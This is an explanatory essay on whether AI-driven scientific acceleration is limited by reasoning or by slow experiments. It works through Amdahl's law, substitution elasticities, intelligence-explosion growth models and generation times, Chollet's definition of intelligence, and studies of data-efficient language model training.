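Medicine has made the least visible progress so far. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments on cells in a week, yet Roche, another drug company, reported in March 2026 that AI had sped up the development of one of its cancer drug candidates by 25%. The two companies use different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Andrew Beam, whose company Lila Sciences sells AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited" and do not depend on the number of experiments. He may be right about discoveries, but a new drug also has to go through trials in patients.

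## Models in which thinking and observing are both needed

The main delay in making a discovery may be finding the right idea, while the main delay in turning it into a drug is running trials. Many people who model progress therefore treat thinking and observing as two inputs, each of which helps until there is too little of the other. Most of their models can be worked through by hand, which makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about.

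### The marginal return to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. They could run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He doesn't believe they would transform the world within days, because building hardware and experimenting on living things take time. He finds it equally implausible that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better thinking would add little.

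Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a particular task, and over what period? He lists five things that could keep the return low:

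1. the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
2. a lack of data
3. intrinsic complexity, including chaos
4. constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone
5. the laws of physics

The first two concern observation directly, and the fourth often does too, because laws restrict experiments on patients. Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Kelly made much the same point about colliders. Amodei adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

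He expects many of these limits to be firm at first and loosen later. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or it might help reform clinical trials. He thinks the key question is how soon this would happen.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei tries to answer this question for biology, where he once worked as a researcher. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Biology would then make in 5 to 10 years the progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

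Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent is what's missing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many successful projects had little money. Some discoveries could also have been made much earlier. He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes.

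These reasons are suggestive, but none is strong. Successful scientists also attract better equipment and more assistants, so repeated success doesn't prove that skill was decisive. The CRISPR example is mixed because biologists spent part of the 25 years finding out what the system did. They noticed the odd repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but only an experiment published in 2007 established that the system protects bacteria from viruses.

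Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a hundred years of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Although a thousand years in ten is the same average pace as a hundred in one, he distinguishes the delay before the first results from the number of results that arrive together. If every new treatment needs four successive rounds of experiments and each round takes a year, no treatment is ready before the end of the fourth year, however many laboratories are working. But if AI systems run a thousand such projects in parallel, a thousand treatments may be ready at that point.

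Better thinking could also shorten some of the rounds. According to Amodei, clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Halving a drug's effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs to detect it. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months. The epidemic also helped, because enough people caught the disease for researchers to see the difference quickly. A cleverer designer who found drugs with large effects would need smaller trials, even though patients' bodies would work no faster.

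Ageing is a harder case because nobody can directly observe that a treatment lets people live to 150 until someone has lived that long. Amodei thinks people might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years, but he admits in a footnote that they might not know by then that they had. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would provide an answer sooner, but researchers would first have to establish that the markers predict how long people live.

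In an online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Another pointed to his footnote on self-improvement. In it, Amodei writes that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. This is in some tension with his own view that intelligence gradually finds ways around those factors, since on that view a much smarter AI might find them sooner.

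### A formula for the speed-up

The argument that slow steps limit the whole is easy to put into a formula. Suppose that a research project takes a time *t*. Researchers spend a share *w* of it waiting for the world and the remaining share, 1 − *w*, thinking. If they start to think *s* times as fast, the thinking takes (1 − *w*)*t*/*s*. If they also cut the waiting by a factor of *e*, it takes *wt*/*e*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

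$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-w}{s}+\dfrac{w}{e}}.$$

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the original version of this argument in 1967, about how much extra processors can speed up a program when only part of it benefits from them.

Suppose a two-year project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments. If the researchers think a thousand times as fast, the year of thought shrinks to about nine hours, but the year of waiting remains, so the project is only twice as fast. If they also cut the waiting tenfold, the project takes about 37 days, which is roughly 20 times as fast. They could do this by running half as many experiments one after another and making each five times as quick.

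The results for a thousandfold increase in the speed of thought (*s* = 1,000) are:

| Share of time spent waiting (*w*) | Waiting unchanged (*e* = 1) | Waiting cut tenfold (*e* = 10) | Waiting cut a hundredfold (*e* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 92 | 526 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 20 | 182 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |

The exact speed of thought hardly matters once it is high. If researchers spend half their time waiting and the wait is cut tenfold, thinking a hundred times as fast gives a speed-up of 18, and thinking a thousand times as fast raises that only to about 20. People can therefore agree about how fast machines will think and still disagree about the pace of progress, because they disagree about *e*, the factor by which the wait can be reduced. Kelly says that experiments take as long as the processes they study, which in effect puts *e* close to 1. Loosemore and Goertzel, and Yudkowsky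 and Soares, think it could be large.

People can forecast the same speed-up while making different assumptions about waiting. Yudkowsky, for example, guessed that AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast would get a fiftyfold speed-up. The formula gives this result if waiting takes up about 2% of their time and isn't reduced, or if it takes up half their time and they reduce it 26-fold.

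Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a similar argument to explain why Amodei expects a century of biology to take 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months. AI can greatly speed up the routine work, but the insights that connect one stage to the next have to come one after another, so adding more AI systems doesn't shorten the sequence. In Liang's model, the slow part is human judgement, such as deciding what one wants and checking the AI's work, and waiting for experiments is a separate, additional delay. A laboratory that keeps people in charge could therefore stay slow even if its experiments became instant.

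### Plausible values for waiting

The share of research time spent waiting differs greatly between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that mathematics and other theoretical subjects will speed up more at first, because software such as Lean can check proofs automatically. Other fields would have to remove delays in testing their results. AI could help with some of these delays, for example by searching medical records for patients who qualify for a drug trial. This would shorten recruitment but not the time patients have to take the drug.

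In biomedicine, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated from published studies that current AI could make research about twice as fast. They think that future AI could speed up mental tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. For a project that divides its time equally between the two, the formula then gives a speed-up of 40. But by physical tasks they mean laboratory work such as preparing samples, and they list biological limits separately. If half of the non-thinking time is laboratory work and the other half is cells growing at their usual rate, the speed-up is

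$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{100}+\dfrac{0.25}{25}+0.25}\approx 3.8.$$

The growing cells, which took up a quarter of the original project, now take up 94% of what is left.

The evidence for the large factors is thin, because much of it concerns single tasks under favourable conditions. In one study reviewed by Hebenstreit and colleagues, robots ran 688 chemical experiments in eight days, about forty times as many as a person could have done at half a day each. But the system handled 16 samples in parallel, so this figure measures output, not the wait for each result. A more informative example is a protein-engineering project that took six months with shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months for the usual approach. Its researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, so most of the six months apparently did not depend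 on how fast proteins can form.

Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but thought it could greatly speed up writing and publishing papers. All eight expected scientists to adopt new tools slowly. On the other hand, the estimates leave out the possibility that simulations will replace biological experiments altogether, which could reduce waiting by much more.

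GPT-5's protein project shows how much a predicted speed-up depends on what counts as waiting. The reactions took five days out of six months, so the project would have been about 36 times as fast if everything else had become instant. Somebody who also counted the months of ordering, preparing and repeating as waiting, and assumed that none of it could shrink, would have predicted almost no speed-up.

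The formula also leaves out several features of real research. People think while they wait, so some of the time saved by faster thought may not shorten a project. The formula describes one fixed project, but a laboratory with spare capacity for thinking might start others. And *s* measures only how fast researchers think, not how good their ideas are, though better ideas may make an experiment unnecessary. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online comment about AI research, argues that activities making up just 1% of the work could limit the speed-up to a factor of 100 if AI did not help with them, but grants that an excellent choice of experiments could partly compensate.

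### How far one input can replace the other

Economists have a more flexible model, in which thinking can replace some observation. They call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let *I* be the amount of inference, *O* the amount of observation and *Y* the pace of progress, with all three equal to 1 today. If both inputs have equal weight, then

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 I^{\rho}+\tfrac12 O^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

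The number *ρ* (rho) expresses how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol, and an agent could make progress with either alone. As *ρ* falls, replacing one with the other becomes harder. At very large negative values, only the scarcer input counts, as with planes and pilots. The formula divides by zero at *ρ* = 0, but as *ρ* approaches 0 the result approaches the square root of *I* × *O*. In that case, a hundred times as much thinking, with observations unchanged, makes progress ten times as fast, and more thinking can keep increasing the speed without limit.

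With a negative *ρ* there is one. If observation stays at 1 and thinking increases without limit, the term *I* to the power of *ρ* shrinks to nothing, which leaves

$$Y_{\max}=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/\rho}=2^{-1/\rho}.$$

This is 2 for *ρ* = −1 and 2⁵, or 32, for *ρ* = −0.2. The ceiling may be a long way off, however:

| *ρ* | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
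| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

With ten times as much thinking, *ρ* = −0.2 and *ρ* = 0 give nearly the same result, but with a million times as much, the results differ by a factor of about 40. Someone who saw only the start of an acceleration would therefore have trouble telling whether it had a ceiling.

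The speed-up formula is the special case *ρ* = −1. With *w* = 0.5, it contains the same expression, with *s* in place of *I* and *e* in place of *O*. Anyone who uses Amdahl's argument therefore assumes that thinking and observing are rather poor substitutes for each other. That's reasonable for a project whose experiments are already fixed, because thinking cannot supply a missing test result. It is less reasonable for a whole field, whose researchers can choose other experiments or other questions.

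### Why today's estimates may mislead

Economists have estimated *ρ* for labour and physical capital, such as machines and buildings. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson reports hearing of values from −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − *ρ*), so this corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If that value also held for thinking and observing, unlimited thought would speed up progress by a factor of less than six.

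Davidson's post is about AI research, where compute plays the role that observation plays here, but several of his reasons for distrusting these estimates apply more widely. Most of the estimates describe the short run. When a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, people get in each other's way, but after some years its managers will have reorganised the work to use them all. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0. If machines that think very fast also reorganise research very fast, the long-run estimates might apply within weeks. This assumes that reorganising takes mostly thought, but a laboratory that needs new instruments still has to build them.

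The estimates also have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. According to Davidson, the ratio of labour to capital in the data often varies by only a factor of about two, while a forecast about superhuman machines involves factors of thousands or millions. Two curves that agree within the measured range can differ enormously outside it. The data also come from firms that hired more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. A much better chemist may no longer need an instrument that a larger group of chemists may have to compete for.

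All of these points are reasons for uncertainty, but only those about longer periods and smarter workers suggest that *ρ* is higher than the estimates. Neither of those two is based on measurements of research that needs physical experiments.

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected to the more basic decision to set both inputs to 1. He imagined a world in which a single slow researcher named Bob does all the work on AI. An economist there could use the same function to argue that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times as fast as Bob. But the real AI industry has nothing close to billions of superintelligences, and it already makes progress much more than a few times as fast as Bob.

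The objection is correct, as the case of *ρ* = −1 shows. If both inputs start at 1, unlimited thinking doubles the pace. If there is already a hundred times as much observation as thinking, because recordings are piling up that nobody has time to study, unlimited thinking multiplies the pace by 101. If there is a hundred times as much thinking as observation, unlimited thinking raises the pace by only 1%. Starting both inputs at 1 with equal weights therefore assumes that thinking and observation are about equally scarce today. A sensible laboratory director would aim for roughly that balance, but she cannot buy observations that no instrument can yet make.

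The function is also symmetrical. When *ρ* is negative, unlimited observation without better thinking also reaches a limit, so a robot company that films millions of hours of work will gain little if its learning method cannot make use of them. Treating observation as a single quantity also ignores how much observations differ in usefulness. A thousand more frames of a falling apple and one good measurement of Mercury's orbit would both raise *O*, but the measurement would be more useful for comparing theories of gravity.

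### Growth that feeds on itself

In the models so far, the extra thinking simply appears. In an intelligence explosion it comes from earlier progress, because better machines design better machines. A common way to describe this is the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r},$$

where *A* is some measure of the machines' ability, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it grows, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines what happens as ability increases. If *r* is 1, a machine that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and ability grows exponentially, doubling again and again in the same time. If *r* is below 1, ability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the doublings crowd together towards a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, because the curve becomes vertical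 there.

Each doubling takes 2 to the power of 1 − *r* times as long as the one before. If *k* is 1 per year and ability starts at 1, then for *r* = 2 ability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half months, and becomes infinite at the end of the year. For *r* = 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. For *r* = 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months, the second fourteen and the third twenty.

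Economists who apply the equation to AI research derive *r* from two opposing effects. Better software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, which speeds progress up. But ideas become harder to find, which slows it down. If doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2 to the power of *λ*, and doubling *A* makes further progress harder by a factor of 2 to the power of *β*, then with a fixed number of computers

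$$r=1+\lambda-\beta.$$

Growth therefore accelerates towards an asymptote if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* = 0.7, for example, *r* is 1.2 if *β* = 0.5 and 0.8 if *β* = 0.9.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have accepted such growth far too readily. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that supporting such a model requires showing that fast growth would continue while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, not just that growth is fast today. In 1960 a well-known model of this type projected an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

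Thorstad also presents evidence that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is good evidence that *β* is above zero, but an explosion requires only that *β* be smaller than *λ*. The drug figures may also partly reflect more expensive observations rather than scarcer ideas, because much of the money pays for trials.

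Whether growth counts as exponential can depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This would give an *r* of 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The equation also has no separate term for observations, so any need researchers have for them must be included in *k* or *r*, and it assumes that every improvement speeds up the next one immediately.

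### Generation time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, dropped this last assumption in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He observes that improvements to AI come in rounds, because somebody or something has to design each system, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next. A process with a fixed generation time, or time per round, completes only a finite number of rounds before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount. So ability can't become infinite by that date, however much the rounds add.

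To get a vertical asymptote, the process has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*, Ord shows that this requires

$$T_1+T_2+T_3+\dots<\infty,$$

and that ability must also grow beyond every limit as the rounds continue. The generation time has to approach zero, and quickly enough. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year also approach zero, but their sum grows forever, so there is no asymptote. Huge gains in each round can't make up for this. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, on the other hand, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

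Ray Solomonoff, whose ideal predictor appeared earlier, published an example in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each time computer speed doubles, the systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year. The total time approaches four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite.

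Now suppose that every round also includes three months of waiting, for example to build and test the new machine, and that faster thought does not shorten it:

| Round | Speed after the round | Thinking time for the round | Finished without waiting | Finished with a three-month wait per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 months | month 24 | month 27 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 months | month 36 | month 42 |
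| 3 | 8 | 6 months | month 42 | month 51 |
| 6 | 64 | 23 days | month 47.3 | month 65.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | month 48 | month 78 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes | month 48 | month 108 |

The wait removes the asymptote. Growth still speeds up at first, but once thinking takes hardly any time, the speed doubles every three months. Progress is still fast, because that is a sixteenfold increase each year. If the wait is instead five years per round, which is plausible for improvements that depend on a long medical study, the first round takes seven years, the second six, and later ones approach five, so even infinitely fast thinking would barely accelerate progress.

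Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A new generation takes decades for the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for the main training run of a model, and seconds for the surrounding software that tells a model how to go about a task. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

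He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and finally ability levels off near some ceiling. This sequence depends on each round multiplying ability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth is eventually linear. If the factor keeps rising, growth remains faster than exponential even when rounds stay the same length, though ability doesn't become infinite in finite time.

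Hardly anyone expects a machine of infinite ability, and Ord doesn't find it reassuring that the asymptote is hard to reach. If AI made research just ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into each year, and he thinks this would already bring many of the dangers. The paper's practical value is that it identifies something to measure, generation times, which Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report.

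The paper does not establish the shortest possible generation time or how much of it is spent waiting for observations. Ord lists limited observation as a possible cause of a ceiling. Existing training data lack much of the information about some fields, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words, so a very intelligent AI could still be unable to learn certain skills.

### When thinking changes the numbers

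All of these models treat some number as fixed that intelligence might change. In the speed-up formula, *s* and *e* are separate, but a better thinker also finds ways to wait less, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Suppose that the two are linked by

$$e=s^{a},$$

where *a* measures how well extra thinking reduces waiting. If *a* is zero and half the time goes on waiting, no amount of thinking can more than double the pace. If *a* is one third, a thousandfold increase in *s* reduces waiting tenfold and gives the speed-up of 20 from the earlier example. A millionfold increase reduces waiting a hundredfold and gives a speed-up of 200. The ceiling has gone, although *a* is quite small.

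Nobody has measured *a*, and it is unlikely to stay constant. The first tenfold cut in the time a laboratory spends waiting may come from ordering supplies in advance and running the robots overnight, but the next may require cells that divide faster than any known cell. If *a* falls to zero at that point, the ceiling returns at a higher level.

Thinking could change *ρ* in a similar way. An accurate simulation of a cell would let calculation replace some experiments, which is what a higher *ρ* means. Researchers would first need observations to build and check the simulation, so *ρ* would rise in stages, with a wait before each. In Ord's model, a machine that invents a quicker way to test its successors lowers the minimum generation time. The growth rate can then start rising again after seeming to level off.

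The share of time spent waiting, *w*, may also rise, which would favour Kelly's view. Faster thinking raises *w* because it shortens the thinking but not the waiting. In the two-year project, waiting takes up half the time at first, but more than 99.9% once thought is a thousand times as fast. *w* may rise further as the easier questions are used up. Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. A very fast thinker would soon answer most of the questions that can be answered from existing data, and would be left with the ones that need a new telescope or a ten-year study.

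## How efficiently people and AI systems learn from experience

The more information today's learners leave unused in existing data, the longer a fast thinker could keep answering new questions before it needed new observations. Theoretical limits on what can be inferred from data are too loose to show how much is left unused, but experiments offer some evidence. Some researchers compare machines with children, who learn to talk from far fewer words than any leading language model has read. Others keep a machine's data fixed and measure how much more it learns with extra compute or a better method.

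### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet made this kind of efficiency the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill alone reveals little, because developers can buy skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. What counts is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weight he gives to each task's importance, the definition is roughly

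$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Chollet defines every term except skill by reference to the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already provides.
- Experience is the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the program.
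- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if someone had the system's starting state and the shortest program that is perfect in training.

He illustrates difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right.

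Suppose the shortest good program for some task is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner that starts with 500 of those bits and absorbs the other 500 at the first showing has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.5, for a total of 1. A slow learner with the same start that absorbs nothing until the fourth showing has experience of 2, for a total of 2.5. If both end up equally skilled at an equally difficult task, the quick learner counts as 2.5 times as intelligent. A quick learner that starts with none of the bits and absorbs all 1,000 at the first showing also has a total of 1 in this part of the formula, although it needed twice as much experience as the quick learner with a head start.

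Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Solomonoff's ideal predictions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but describes such efficiency as a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself says that other definitions can be valid.

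His definition also leaves out computation, time and energy, which he mentions as possible additions. A system that thinks for a million times as long about the same observations counts as more intelligent if it ends up more skilled. The definition is therefore a good measure of how well reasoning can replace observation, but not of the resources the reasoning uses.

### A child's words and a model's text

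Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). One track allows fewer than 10 million words and another fewer than 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls these limits developmentally realistic and contrasts them with the trillions of words that current models are typically trained on.

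For a model trained on 20 trillion words, the larger budget gives a ratio of 200,000 to one. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks this comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in. In talks he gave in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. The child's eyes have then delivered

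$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\approx1.15\times10^{14}\text{ bytes}.$$

LeCun estimated that a large model's training text contains 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 20 trillion words. At three bytes per token, that is 9 × 10¹³ bytes, slightly less than the child has received. Earlier in 2024 he had assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which makes the child's total ten times larger.

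Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, however, as the nearly identical images of the coffee pot showed. The last row of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that a child's visual data could be compressed a thousandfold and text tenfold:

| What is counted | Child | Model | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 20 trillion | model, 200,000 times |
| Bytes, at 1 per fibre per second | 115 trillion | 90 trillion | child, 1.3 times |
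| Bytes, at 10 per fibre per second | 1,150 trillion | 90 trillion | child, 13 times |
| Bytes after compression | 0.115 trillion | 9 trillion | model, 78 times |

Which row applies depends on the skill. Visual data are relevant to catching a ball but matter less for grammar, since children born blind also learn to talk. Pictures have so far given machines little help with language. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry in a track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. That may reflect poor methods rather than a lack of useful information in the images.

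None of the rows compares a child and a model with the same abilities. A leading model can discuss contract law in dozens of languages, which no child can do after 100 million words. Chollet argues that a fair comparison should hold skill fixed and measure how much experience each learner needs to reach it. The BabyLM budgets come closer to this, but their text is not quite what a child hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first edition's text was developmentally plausible, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

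### What people inherit

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised a different objection in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, so they cannot have learned these skills from their own experience. The necessary wiring evolved over many generations and was passed on through the genome. On this view, a child's years of listening are only the last stage of a much longer process, so comparing them with a machine's entire training is biased against the machine.

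Zador also pointed out that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying where each one goes would take about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would therefore need some 600,000 times as many bits as the genome has. The genome can only contain rules for growing a brain, and Zador thinks this limit may favour rules that generalise well.

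Chollet agrees that evolution passes on very little information, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a long time. He suggests that people inherit knowledge of four things: objects, which persist and move as wholes; agents, which are objects that pursue goals; small numbers; and basic geometry. People share most of this knowledge with other primates.

How much evolution adds to the child's side of the comparison again depends on what we count. The whole genome holds less than a hundred-thousandth of the data that LeCun estimates a child receives through vision. But a few bits of prior knowledge can save a great deal of experience, as Laplace's assumption about coins does, and evolution needed an enormous number of lives to find the bits in the genome. An engineer would avoid that search if reasoning were enough to work out the same priors, but might have to repeat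 much of it if trial and error were the only way to find them.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes is optimistic that a shortcut exists. He argues that the human brain's way of learning must be fairly simple, since it fits into a small genome and evolved from the chimpanzee's with few changes. People have used it to learn farming, science and rocketry. He guesses that researchers will eventually train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, though he does not defend that figure in the essay.

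The human brain proves that a physical learner can be this efficient, at least with the right priors and a human childhood, but we can't tell from this how hard the method is to find. Byrnes also mentions that a person can learn to use a new remote-controlled robot within a few hours. But that person has already spent decades controlling a body, so they learn quickly partly because of earlier practice.

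### Reading the same text again

Comparisons with children make it hard to separate the effects of data, priors and skill. Experiments that keep the data fixed avoid this problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what developers should do when text runs short, since the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while training compute grows fourfold. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute, then measured how well each model predicted unseen text.

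The obvious ways to use the compute are to train on the same text repeatedly and to train a larger model. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier research found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit quickly declines. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes, or too large a model, made predictions worse because the models overfit, learning accidental details of the training text that did not carry over to other text.

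Two changes helped. The researchers strengthened weight decay, which constantly pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero, so that they stay large only where the data repeatedly support a pattern. Weight decay acts as a prior in favour of simpler models, and the largest models needed about thirty times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble probably helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns.

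The best model trained with the standard method was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely ones. Kim and colleagues estimated that stronger weight decay would reduce this number to 31 if models could be made arbitrarily large, and that combining unlimited numbers of such models in an ensemble would reduce it to 24. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 24. They extrapolated this estimate from curves fitted to the limits of other curves. To match the best ensemble they trained, the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text. That ensemble had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 700 times as many as the usual rule of thumb recommends for so little text.

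The gain stayed above fivefold when the researchers repeated the analysis with up to 1.6 billion tokens. But they also estimated that a model trained on unlimited text would be about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. With these methods, therefore, a model trained on only 200 million tokens would remain far behind one trained on unlimited text, even with infinite compute.

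Kim and colleagues then had a model generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model predicted better than the model that generated the text. The generated text added no new observations, so the improvement came entirely from reprocessing the original ones.

The largest gain came in mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing small model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With an earlier team's settings, its average score on three tests rose from 24% to 31%. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised the score to 34%, repeated passes to 36%, and an ensemble of eight models to 41%. The earlier settings needed the full 73 billion tokens to reach 39%, so they report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain comes from correcting poor settings, because they did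 not retune the run on 73 billion tokens. Going from four models to eight added only a quarter of a percentage point, so the benefit of a larger ensemble had nearly run out.

### Hundreds of passes

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with less text. Inspired by Solomonoff's ideal predictor, they combined many models instead of relying on the best one. Their method has three steps:

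1. During a training run, the learning rate (how much each batch of text changes the model) repeatedly rises and falls. Each time the model settles, the researchers save a copy.
2. Later copies learn partly from the text and partly from the predictions of the copy before.
3. The researchers weight the copies by how well they jointly predict text that none of them has trained on.

The combined model, made from 128 saved copies and trained with 256 passes over 100 million tokens, predicted as well as an ordinary model trained on about 12 times as much text. Increasing the number of passes to 960 raised this only to 12.9 times. Nearly four times as much training therefore added the equivalent of about 7% more data, which is consistent with the gain approaching a limit.

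Improving the method helped more than adding compute. An ordinary ensemble needed 256 passes to reach a tenfold gain, and the new method reached it after about 56. Any particular method levels off, so a forecast of how far reasoning can replace data depends on how often someone finds a better method, which these experiments don't estimate.

The BabyLM results support the same conclusion, though they do not yield a comparable multiple because everyone in a track has the same amount of text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports a strong correlation between an entry's performance and the compute used to train it. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives the current rules, which allow at most ten passes over the text but do not limit compute. It also reports that the model that won the 2025 language-task ranking with the 10-million-word budget learned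 by filling in hidden words, and that the choice of words to hide changed as it learned.

### Two hours of Atari

In fixed-data experiments on games, unlike those on text, the agent's own actions determine what it observes. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 old video games. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human reference score. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which attributes the human scores to professional players.

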